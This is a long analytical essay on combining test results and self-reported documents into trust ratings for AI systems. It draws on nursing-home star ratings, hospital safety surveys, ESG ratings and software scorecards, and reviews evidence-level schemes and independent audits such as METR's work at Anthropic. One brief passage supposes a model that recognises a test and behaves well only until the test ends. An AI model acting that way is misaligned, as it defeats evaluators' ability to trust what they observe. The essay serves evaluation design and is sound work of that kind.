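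The main results mark 13 of the 70 scores as estimated, but a separate table of sources labels 27 as estimated. Ulurmak and Kurban say the two tables record different things, since a score can combine reported and estimated parts. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because the table of sources has its own label for mixed scores. For example, the table of sources labels GPT-5.3's score for resisting 100 attacks as estimated, but the main results don't.

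According to the table of sources, eight of the ten scores for resisting 100 attacks are estimates. The auditability scores of all six open models, each 0.33, are also estimates. The audit's largest gap between open and closed models is in auditability, so that gap depends on numbers not taken directly from a published source.

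## What mixed scores did in nursing homes, hospitals, finance and software

Nobody has followed AI systems long enough to learn whether those with high trust ratings cause less harm than those with low ones, but some older ratings in other fields can be checked against years of outcomes. The US government has published star ratings of nursing homes since December 2008, and researchers can compare the stars with complaints, hospital bills and deaths.

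The comparison with AI isn't exact. Nursing home inspectors observe care directly, so their findings are the closest equivalent to test results, while the homes themselves supply much of the other data. The ratings are therefore most informative about what happens when a rater combines outside evidence with evidence from the organizations being rated.

### How the Five-Star system builds its overall rating

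The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main US public health insurance programmes, rates each nursing home from one to five stars on inspections, staffing and quality measures, then gives it an overall rating.

State inspectors arrive unannounced about once a year and spend several days in the home. They record violations, and more serious and widespread ones count for more. Staffing ratings depend on nursing hours per resident and staff turnover, which CMS calculates from payroll data the homes submit. The quality measures cover outcomes such as falls and bedsores. In 2023, 10 of the 15 measures came from assessments that the homes wrote about their own residents, and five came from claims that hospitals and others submit to Medicare for payment.

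CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) sets out how to combine the three ratings:

1. Start with the inspection rating.
2. Add a star if staffing has five stars, or subtract one if it has one star.
3. Do the same for the quality measures.

The overall rating can't go above five stars or below one, and a home with one inspection star can gain only one more. *CMS updates five star QM rating thresholds in July 2026 refresh* (2026), by the accounting firm Plante Moran, indicates that gaining or losing the fifth quality star still affects the overall rating.

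| | Inspection | Staffing | Quality measures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Home A** | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Home B** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Home C** | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

CMS limits homes like C because it doesn't want the other ratings to outweigh visits by trained inspectors who may have found very serious problems. A still ranks above B, even though inspectors found B's care better. Even a home that inspectors recently cited for abuse that harmed a resident can have four stars overall. CMS caps the home's inspection rating at two stars, but the other two ratings can each add one.

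Under this rule, unlike a weighted average, most changes in staffing and quality don't affect the overall rating. A home that improves its staffing from two stars to four gains nothing overall, while one that moves from four to five gains a whole star. A home just below five stars therefore has a strong incentive to gain a few more points, honestly or not.

### Did better self-reports mean better care?

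*Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) studied 1,219 California nursing homes from 2009 to 2013, when homes reported their own staffing levels and most quality data. Over those five years, the share of homes with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40% to 60%. The share with four or five stars overall rose from 35% to 55%, while inspection ratings stayed the same.

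That contrast is weaker evidence of inflated reports than it looks. CMS grades inspections on a curve, giving five stars to the top 10% of homes in each state and one star to the bottom 20%, so inspection ratings could not all have risen even if every home had improved.

The researchers also found that inspection ratings had a correlation of only about 0.2 with each of the self-reported ratings in the same year, and that self-reports had a slightly negative correlation (−0.094) with the next year's inspections. If homes had improved, later inspectors would probably have noticed. However, staffing and quality ratings also had a correlation of only about 0.2 with each other, so the weak correlations may partly be because the three ratings measure different things.

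Han and colleagues used complaints to the state as a better check. If stars gained from self-reported data reflected better care, homes with those stars should have had fewer complaints than other homes with the same inspection rating. The study found no significant difference except among homes with four inspection stars. Among homes with the same *overall* rating, complaints did vary with the inspection rating.

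This suggests that inspections were the better guide to care, but the comparison favoured them. CMS counts violations found during complaint investigations towards the inspection rating, so some of the same complaints probably affected both the ratings and the complaint counts. The self-reports had some value too. Homes averaging five stars on the two self-reported ratings had 3.1 complaints on average, and those averaging 1 to 1.5 stars had 6.1. These averages don't adjust for home size or inspection results.

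To estimate how many homes had inflated their reports, the researchers picked out 1,345 yearly records from homes that seemed to report honestly. These homes had gained no stars from self-reporting and had fewer complaints than was typical for homes with similar self-reports. The researchers then used a statistical model of these records to predict the highest plausible rating for each of the other 3,033. The actual rating was higher in 184 cases (6%). A looser threshold flagged 379 (12.5%). The journal version, *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018), puts the figure at 6% to 8.5% of the suspect group.

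The model learned only from homes that had gained no stars, so it may have flagged some homes that earned their stars. It would also have missed homes that exaggerated only a little. The study did not check any home's reports against what happened there.

The nursing homes did have a financial motive to get higher ratings. Those with five stars overall made an average profit of $16.88 per resident per day, compared with $10.44 for those with three.

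### What payroll and hospital records revealed

Journalists had already noticed the gap between inspections and self-reports. In 2014 the New York Times looked at 50 homes on a federal watch list for poor care. Nearly two-thirds had four or five stars for staffing and quality measures, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a non-profit that represents patients.

By 2013, about 60% of all nursing homes in California had four or five stars for quality measures. If the national share was similar, a home on the watch list was about as likely to have good self-reported ratings as any other home. Those ratings would then have barely helped to distinguish the worst homes from the rest (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

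After the article, CMS announced that it would rely less on self-reports. In 2018 it replaced homes' own reports of their average nursing hours with daily payroll records. Average staffing figures then "plummeted", according to a second Times investigation, published in March 2021. The Times analysed millions of payroll records, 373,000 inspection reports and the finances of more than 10,000 homes. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reprinted a shortened version as *Nursing home data blemishes the ratings*.

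Payroll records are harder to falsify than an average typed into a form, and CMS audits some of them. A home that submits no staffing data, or fails an audit, gets one star for staffing. But accurate records can still mislead. One North Dakota home had five stars for staffing while residents complained of shortages, and half of its nursing hours in 2019 came from administrators. CMS counts nurses with administrative duties in its staffing figures, so the home could get credit for those hours without misreporting them.

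The quality measures had a similar problem. If a resident breaks a hip and goes to hospital, the hospital bills Medicare whether or not the home records the fall, so University of Chicago researchers used these bills to check the reports of 13,179 homes from 2011 to 2017. The trade publication McKnight's reports that homes had left out 40% of the major falls that put residents in hospital, and a third of the hospitalisations for bedsores.

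The health department's inspector general repeated the exercise more recently, starting from 42,864 falls in hospital claims, according to LTCCC (2026), an advocacy group for nursing home residents. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, published in September 2025, gives the result in its title. Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls that investigators found.

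Suppose two nursing homes each have 200 residents. The first has 10 serious falls and reports all of them, so its published rate is 5%. The second has 16 but reports only four, so its published rate is 2%. A family comparing these rates would choose the second home, which is more dangerous but reported fewer of its falls. The Washington Times (2025) describes a real five-star home that reported only three of 13 serious falls. Its published fall rate was 1.3%, below the national average of 3.4%.

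Neither study shows how often homes left falls out on purpose. Some may have been careless, though the reason makes little difference to a family choosing a home. The checks covered only falls serious enough to require a hospital stay.

CMS now checks more of nursing homes' self-reports against other records. It planned to add insurance claims in January 2026 to its measure of antipsychotic drugs, which homes can misuse to sedate residents. CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) estimates that this raises the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%, an increase of about one-sixth, without any change in prescribing. The inspector general still lists both of its recommendations on falls and other quality measures as unimplemented.

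CMS also regularly raises the thresholds for quality stars, usually by half the average improvement in homes' scores. This slows the drift towards five stars, but the agency can't tell how much of the improvement is real. If most homes exaggerate, an honest home can lose a star when the threshold rises, even though its care is as good as before.

### Problems with the inspections

The Times investigation also found problems with the evidence that inspectors collected themselves. About 70% of homes had more staff than usual on inspection days in 2019, with an average increase of 25 staff hours, or 8%. At more than 800 homes, the inspection day was the best-staffed day of the year. Many homes apparently knew when the unannounced inspections were coming.

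Inspectors also graded some serious harm leniently. In one case they concluded that an employee had raped a resident, but classified the violation as causing potential rather than actual harm, and the home kept its five stars. Later in 2021 the Times found at least 2,700 dangerous incidents missing from the ratings, according to PNHP, a group of doctors who support national health insurance. CMS has since begun showing violations that a home is disputing, but it doesn't count them in the rating until the dispute ends.

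Residents of five-star homes were roughly as likely to die of Covid-19 as those of one-star homes. This is weaker evidence against the ratings than the unreported falls are, because outbreaks depended heavily on local infection rates. Still, many families relied on the stars during the pandemic because they couldn't visit, and would have expected a five-star home to be safer.

The overall rating now also affects how closely inspectors examine a home. In July 2026 CMS (2026) announced that about 12% of homes would get shorter inspections by fewer inspectors, starting in September. To qualify, a home must have five stars overall, submit accurate data, not have changed ownership recently, and have had no citations for harm or substandard care in the last inspection cycle. These conditions exclude many bad homes, and the agency can still order a full inspection. But a home could get its fifth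 star from its own reports and then face a less thorough check of whether those reports were true.

### Hospitals that graded their own safety practices

The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit founded by large US employers, runs a voluntary survey in which hospitals report their own safety practices, such as training staff in teamwork and having leaders review safety problems. The survey is more like an AI company's policy checklist than a count of falls is, because it mostly covers what a hospital does to prevent harm rather than how much harm occurs.

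*Association Between Hospital-Reported Leapfrog Safe Practices Scores and Inpatient Mortality* (Kernisan, Lee and colleagues, 2009) compared the survey scores of 155 hospitals with death rates in about 1.8 million hospital stays. The study divided the hospitals into four groups by score and adjusted for differences between patients. From the lowest-scoring group to the highest, the death rates were 1.97%, 2.04%, 1.96% and 2.00%.

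Death rates can miss a practice's benefits, since it could prevent many injuries but few deaths. Smith, Reichert and colleagues (2017) used more specific outcomes in *Dissecting Leapfrog*, which covered 1,089 hospitals that had reported their practices. None of the practice scores was associated with rates of two common infections that patients catch from tubes in their veins or bladders. One score, for feedback to staff, was associated with a lower chance of a Medicare penalty for harm to patients.

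More than half of the hospitals had given themselves perfect marks on every practice but one, so the scores barely distinguished careful hospitals from those that had the practices only on paper. The results therefore don't show that the practices themselves are useless.

Leapfrog combined these reports with Medicare's outcome data in the letter grade that patients saw for each hospital. The practice scores from the reports had almost no measurable link to infections, but they could change the grade. Smith and colleagues tested how much they mattered by giving invented scores to 1,080 hospitals that hadn't reported any. A median score raised the grade of 49% of these hospitals by at least one letter, and a score from the bottom 1% lowered the grade of 98% by at least one.

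### Why sustainability ratings disagree

Investors use sustainability ratings to judge how well companies are run and how they treat their workers and the environment. Like AI company scorecards, these ratings combine policies, reported figures and public controversies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of them. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

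The researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories so that they could divide the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Measurement** | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits from workers | 56% |
| **Scope** | One rater counts lobbying, another leaves it out | 38% |
| **Weight** | Two raters count both topics but disagree about which matters more | 6% |

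If the same is true of AI scorecards, agreeing on weights would remove little of the disagreement. Two raters could both give "cybersecurity" 20% of the total and reach opposite conclusions if one attacked the model and the other read the company's security policy. Weights can still determine the order of two close competitors, as they did for the invented models P and Q.

Berg and colleagues also found that a rater who scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. This could happen if an analyst's general impression of a company influences each judgement. Staff who grade an AI company's documents after seeing its test results could make the same mistake, and readers would then wrongly treat the two scores as independent evidence.

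This study measures whether raters agree, and doesn't compare their ratings with later harm.

### Security checks and known flaws in software

OpenSSF Scorecard, from the Open Source Security Foundation, is an automated tool that checks how a software project is run. For example, it checks whether someone reviews each code change and whether the project has a security policy. It scores each check from 0 to 10 and combines the scores into a total. Nearly all of this is surface evidence, because the tool reads the project's public records without attacking the software.

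Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2023), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, compared these scores with the number of reported security flaws in packages from npm and PyPI, two large collections of reusable code. The most useful checks for predicting the number of flaws were active maintenance, code review, protection against unapproved changes, and a security policy. But the models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in that number, and packages with higher total scores had more reported flaws.

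Good practices can accompany more reported flaws without making software less secure. Suppose two packages each contain 20 flaws. A hundred researchers study the popular one and report ten of them, while only the author looks at the other, which has one report. The popular package is also more likely to have enough volunteers to review changes and write a security policy. It would then have a better score and more reported flaws, even though the two packages are equally flawed. A project may also adopt a security policy because someone found a serious flaw in its code.

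Zahan and colleagues conclude that other factors probably influence the counts and that both measures need refining. Anyone who tries to validate an AI trust rating against incident reports will have the same difficulty, because little-known products also look better in those records. Dividing by the number of users would help, but journalists and researchers give famous products far more attention per user.

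### Keeping trials and observational studies apart

Medical researchers have long had to decide whether to merge stronger and weaker evidence. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get a treatment. In a non-randomised study, doctors or patients choose, so the treated patients may have been healthier to begin with. The *Cochrane Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Interventions*, a standard guide to summarising medical research, advises reviewers who include both kinds of study not to pool them but to analyse them separately, after which they can compare the results.

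One reason is that pooling normally gives more weight to more precise studies, and a study can be both precise and wrong. Suppose a trial of 400 patients finds that a drug has no effect on deaths. A study of 40,000 insurance records finds 20% fewer deaths among people who took it, but only because doctors gave it to healthier patients. If weight is proportional to the number of patients, the pooled estimate is:

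(400 × 0% + 40,000 × 20%) / 40,400 = 19.8%

The trial barely affects the answer, and the 40,000 records would make the margin of error small. Adding more records would shrink the margin further but would not correct the mistake.

Both medical studies were designed to measure the drug's effect on deaths. A harmful-request test and a policy checklist measure different things, so the case for analysing them separately is stronger in AI than in medicine.

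### Which lessons carry over to AI

The most useful lesson from nursing homes is to check self-reports against records that someone else kept for another purpose. Hospitals billed for treating falls whether or not the homes reported them, so investigators could use the bills to find unreported falls. AI raters will have more trouble finding such records, because a chatbot's dangerous answer usually leaves no billing record. Business customers' logs, court filings and insurance claims might cover some kinds of harm. A rater could compare these with the incidents a developer has disclosed and, if many are missing from the disclosures, treat the developer's other reports with more caution.

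These numbers don't carry over to AI. Nursing homes didn't report 43% of serious falls under one set of rules and incentives, and AI developers may omit a much larger or smaller share of their failures.

AI also changes too fast for the same kind of validation. CMS bases a nursing home's inspection rating mainly on its last two annual inspections, and most quality measures cover a year. That works tolerably well for nursing homes because their staff and managers change gradually. An AI developer may replace a model several times in that period, so few people would still be using the model by the time researchers had collected enough outcomes to check its rating. A developer's record of honest reporting lasts longer than any one model, and raters could start compiling it now.

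CMS could also treat inspections as the most reliable of its three ratings because homes are limited in how much they can prepare for a visit. Payroll records later showed that extra staff had raised nursing hours by 8% on inspection day. A model that recognises a test could behave perfectly until the test ends, and an outside rater who can't see logs of the model's ordinary use would have no comparable records to check.

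## Ways to report tests and documents without merging them

The easiest way to avoid the problems of a mixed score is to report the test and document scores separately. Evaluators can also use more demanding methods, such as labeling the evidence behind each rating, setting minimum requirements that strengths elsewhere cannot offset, or giving a range where evidence is missing.

### Separate scores side by side

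A rater could print the invented chatbot's 92% test score beside the 60% score for its maker's policy. Readers could then see bad test results even when the paperwork is good. This takes no extra work, because the rater would need both figures to calculate an average anyway.

Kim and colleagues argue that the process behind a system and its results are each an incomplete signal of quality, which is a reason to keep the document score even though dropping it would be simpler still. They don't try to show that a better process causes better results, so neither should stand in for the other.

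The main cost of separate scores falls on readers, who may not know which product to choose. If two scores are unrelated, one of two randomly chosen products leads on both only half the time. With *k* unrelated scores, the chance that one product leads on all of them is:

2 × (1/2)^*k*

For six scores, one for each RiskRubric pillar, that is about 3%. Real scores often rise and fall together, which makes the choice easier, but many pairs will still have no clear winner.

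Document scores can also determine how readers rank products, even when nobody averages them with test scores. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning the leading models' scores were bunched together. If every product on a page scores between 94 and 97 on tests, readers will probably choose by the document scores. A company can also advertise whichever score is higher, and "95 for safety documentation" is easily shortened to "95 for safety".

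### A label for the evidence behind each rating

An *evidence level* is a label beside a rating that shows how the rater knows it, from a developer's statement up to independent testing. (The provenance labels in Evaluation Cards show who reported a result, and RiskRubric's confidence index shows how many scanners contributed to a score, which are related but different facts.)

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, October 2026) sets out a detailed version for AI agents. It covers one released version of an agent and 40 capabilities, such as whether a run has a limit on steps, time or spending, and whether a person must approve actions with real-world effects. Each capability gets a rating from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) and a separate evidence level.

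| Evidence level | Where the evidence comes from | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| **E0** | Nowhere, because the assessor couldn't check | 0 |
| **E1** | Documentation | 0.50 |
| **E2** | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| **E3** | The developer's own test runs, after integrity checks | 0.85 |
| **E4** | A published set of tests that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| **E5a** | The assessor's own tests | 1.00 |
| **E5b** | Tests by someone independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 |

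Evidence levels E1 and E2 are surface evidence, while levels E3 and up come from running the agent. An approval step that is excellent as described gets a score of 3 at evidence level E1, so the reader can see both that the design is good and that the description is the only evidence for it.

Other fields already report a rating separately from how rigorously it was checked. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Naik and colleagues cite these levels as a precedent because they describe how rigorous the evaluation was, regardless of which security functions the maker claims. A smart card that does one simple job can therefore have a higher level than an operating system with dozens of security features.

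Under AS 1105, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), auditors of US public companies can't rely on inquiry alone, which is the weakest form of evidence. An auditor who has only asked staff whether a control works can't conclude that it does. The auditor must also do something else, such as inspecting records or repeating the procedure. Under the same rule, an AI company's answer to a rater's survey would need support from records or tests before it could earn a high evidence level.

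AgentStripes doesn't keep the two facts completely apart, because it also multiplies them to compute a score:

Credit for a capability = rating / 3 × evidence credit

A strong mechanism that appears only in the documentation receives 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50. An adequate one that the assessor found in the code receives 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. These credits alone make the two mechanisms look nearly equal, so Naik and colleagues also publish the ratings and evidence levels separately.

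Labeling takes work because the rater has to trace every rating to its source. Labels can also mislead if a developer gets the "tested" label with an easy test. AgentStripes counts test runs only if they meet a minimum standard. For example, to show that an agent resists instructions planted by an attacker, the tester must try at least 20 attacks that the developer hasn't seen, five times each, and none may trigger a harmful action.

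Even that is a fairly weak test. If 20 different attacks all fail, similar attacks could still succeed up to 14% of the time (the 95% upper bound), and repeating the same attacks may not lower that bound much.

### Minimum requirements

A *gate* is a minimum requirement that high scores elsewhere cannot offset. An early example in machine learning is the ML Test Score, a 2017 checklist for deciding whether a system is ready for real use. It has 28 tests in four sections of seven. A team gets half a point for doing a test by hand and a full point for automating it, and the final score is the lowest of the four section totals. A team with totals of 7, 7, 6 and 1 gets a 1, although its average is 5.25.

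AgentStripes gives an agent one level, or "stripe", for every 12.5 points of its weighted score, up to seven. Gates then limit how many stripes the agent can keep.

| Level | What the gates require |
|---|---|
| **1** | The agent's purpose, tools and instructions for running it are clear enough to assess, and the release contains no passwords or keys |
| **2** | The main safety capabilities are at least adequate |
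| **3–4** | The developer's own runs show the safety behaviour |
| **5–6** | Rerunnable tests or the assessor's own tests show it |
| **7** | Fully independent tests show it |

If the only evidence for all 40 capabilities is excellent documentation, the agent scores 50. That is enough for four levels, but the gates limit it to two. Two is still generous for an agent whose safeguards may not exist, and it gets that far because the gates for the first two levels check the rating but not the evidence level. Naik and colleagues plan to require evidence from code for nearly all of these gates.

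A developer could also pass a gate without having a working safeguard, with an approval step that approves everything by default or a step limit so high that no run reaches it. Someone reading the code might miss this, but a well-designed test run should expose it.

Gates also mean that some improvements raise the score by a whole level while others don't change it, as with the nursing home rule that starts from the inspection rating.

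### A range where evidence is missing

When an assessor can't check a gate, AgentStripes reports a range of levels and uses the lower end as the headline, so a developer can't raise the level by hiding evidence. Suppose an agent meets every other requirement for level two, but nobody could find out whether its runs have a limit. AgentStripes reports level one, with a range of one to two.

The underlying score is easier to game because it normally leaves out any capability the assessors couldn't check. A developer could therefore gain by making a weak capability hard to find, provided it isn't part of a gate. Unchecked capabilities count as zero only if the assessors could check fewer than 70% of the capabilities that apply, or if fewer than 20 capabilities count towards the score.

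Like the earlier range of 36 to 96, this creates a problem for buyers, because someone who requires level two can't tell whether this agent qualifies.

### AgentStripes on 30 code repositories

Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public repositories of agent software. Three language-model judges rated each repository from its code and documentation. The judges used no evidence from running the agents, so no repository could be rated above level two.

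| Result | Repositories |
|---|---|
| **Level 1** | 17 |
| **Level 2** | 1 |
| **Undetermined, between 0 and 1** | 9 |
| **Undetermined, between 1 and 2** | 3 |

The 12 undetermined results reflect the assessment more than the agents. The judges saw extracts from a median of 11 files, while the median agent folder held more than 130. Whenever they couldn't rate a capability that a gate required, the information they needed was in the release but not in their extracts. Counting missing evidence as failure would have put nine agents at level zero because the judges hadn't seen the relevant files.

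A second set of judges looked at the same extracts and gave 27 of the 30 agents the same level as the first set had. But in a comparison of 22 agents, most of which also had different extracts, only 11 levels matched, no better than chance. The judges still mostly agreed on the capabilities that both sets could rate. The levels changed because one missing file can leave a gate undetermined, so gates can make a result more sensitive to gaps in the evidence than an average would.

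Gates also change which arbitrary choices the rater has to defend, from the exact weight of documents to the level of each minimum. When Naik and colleagues randomly varied the weights, evidence credits and other scoring settings 2,000 times, no trial changed more than one of the 30 final levels. But relaxing the safety gate from "adequate" to "basic" changed 13.

The results can still be useful to a developer. Seven of the repositories were frameworks (toolkits for building agents), and six of these failed the safety gate. Three of the six failed only because a safeguard they include, such as an approval step, is switched off by default. From an average, the developers would have learned only that their score was a little low.

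This doesn't show that agents with more stripes are safer. Naik and colleagues chose the thresholds, weights and credits by judgement, haven't calibrated them against outcomes, and haven't validated the levels. They revised the rules after seeing results from the same 30 repositories. Under the earlier rules, 26 agents would have been at level one and four at level two. The judges were all from one model family, and no human rated the agents for comparison. The software found 99% of the judges' quotations in the files they cited, but nobody has checked whether the quotations support the ratings.

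Naik and colleagues propose a validation study that would include attacking agents that have the same score but different gate results. If the agents that failed the safety gate don't misbehave more often than those that passed, the gate isn't working. For now, the researchers advise against using the levels for public rankings or for deciding whether to deploy an agent.

### Levels of assurance for company audits

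In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for audits of whole AI companies. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
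| **AAL-1** | Weeks or a few months, with access to several model versions and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| **AAL-2** | Months, with logs, release decisions and interviews across the company | Cherry-picked test results, and broken policies in the areas sampled | Problems in areas not sampled, and sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
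| **AAL-3** | Several years, with full access | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| **AAL-4** | Continuous, with checks on computing hardware | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for company scorecards. At AAL-1 auditors run their own tests but largely accept the company's statements without checking them, while at AAL-2 they base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. They might rerun some of the company's internal tests, or read the records of a release to see whether anyone followed the policy. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't feasible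 when they wrote.

Every level includes both tests and documents, so an audit report would still need to label each conclusion with the kind of evidence that supports it. A company could also steer a low-level audit towards its best-behaved product and leave out riskier internal models. Several of the paper's contributors work for groups that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know what access auditors need, but their employers would also benefit if audits became standard.

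### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators gained much more access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

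A scorecard that records only "reviewed by METR" doesn't show how much evidence METR had, which can differ even between sections of the same report. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. For the other section, on AI that speeds up AI research, METR also had extensive internal data.

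The section on research speed shows how inside access can correct a document. According to the public report, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster but, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) also reported, not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true speed-up was more than twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

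"Less than two" is true of 1.97, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's evaluators concluded in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the report had understated the acceleration. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

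METR made the correction without testing any unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment. Brinsa adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. This was therefore surface evidence, but of a kind outside raters never see.

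The investigation also shows why auditors don't rely on inquiry alone. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Using benchmark records and other data, most of its team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The two figures measure different things, and a rater who had only the staff's answers could easily have mistaken the first for the second.

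Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and explain whether a finding depended on them. This is much better than omitting the evidence silently, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement. The finding's evidence label should read something like "independent review of internal records, mostly redacted".

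Evaluators can sometimes get a document corrected with less access. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, published its original and updated reviews, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

### The case for a single score

All these methods require more thought from readers, and many won't give it. A buyer comparing 30 tools has to accept or reject each one. If the rater doesn't combine the evidence, the buyer will, probably in a hurry and without working out what the weights imply. The public has even less time. A single grade also puts pressure on companies, because a D in a headline is harder for an executive to ignore than a page of findings.

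Some evidence suggests that a composite can match expert judgement. Naik and colleagues cite CLEAR, which combines an agent's cost, speed, effectiveness, reliability and assurance into one number. When 15 managers of company AI deployments judged how ready agents were for use, their judgements had a correlation of 0.83 with CLEAR, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. But the study compared CLEAR with a single indicator, not with a set of separate scores, and the managers could have been wrong. CLEAR also gets its evidence by running agents, so this result doesn't support adding company documents to a composite.

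Raters can meet much of this demand with a gated grade that has its evidence level printed beside it. Suppose a rater gives no grade until someone has tested the system. A score below 70 on the tests is an F, 70 to 79 a C, 80 to 89 a B, and 90 or more an A. Documents get their own score and can't raise the letter. Here are four of the invented systems from earlier examples, with assumptions added about who ran the tests:

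| System | Tests | Documents | Weighted average (60% tests) | Gated grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50, by outsiders | 95 | 68 | F, independently tested |
| **B** | 75, by outsiders | 50 | 65 | C, independently tested |
| **The chatbot** | 92, by its maker | 60 | 79 | A, tested by its maker |
| **An untested system** | None | 90 | 90 if the rater drops the blank | No grade, documents only |

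Buyers still get a letter grade to act on, and the untested system no longer ranks first. Companies also have better incentives. A's developer can raise its grade only by making the system do better on the tests, and the chatbot's maker can improve its label by letting outsiders run the tests. A rater could still make grades conditional on documents where reading them is a good check, for instance by withholding a grade from any product whose maker offers no way to report a failure.

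The label only partly answers the objection, because many people will remember the chatbot's A and forget that it rests on its maker's own test. The rater could cap such grades at C, much as AgentStripes caps agents whose safety nobody has shown in runs. But a C could then mean either that outsiders found mediocre behaviour or that the maker reported excellent behaviour, which would bring back some of the confusion the label was meant to prevent.

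Raters also can't control which parts of a result others repeat. METR's staff would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace, and they limited their estimate to well-specified tasks. In the one-sentence summary of its story, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the range and the limit. Naik and colleagues have a rule that a number of stripes alone is not a result, but they can't make news outlets follow it.

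Setting the minimum at 70 points is as much a judgement as choosing a weight, and the developer of a system that scores 69 will have a fair complaint. The design suits products better than companies, because no single test shows how well a company is run.

The hardest problem is that most products would have no grade. For example, more than 5,000 of the agent tool servers that CraftedTrust scored would go ungraded, because it had never probed them. A competitor that graded them all from their documentation would look more useful to a buyer who needs an answer today.
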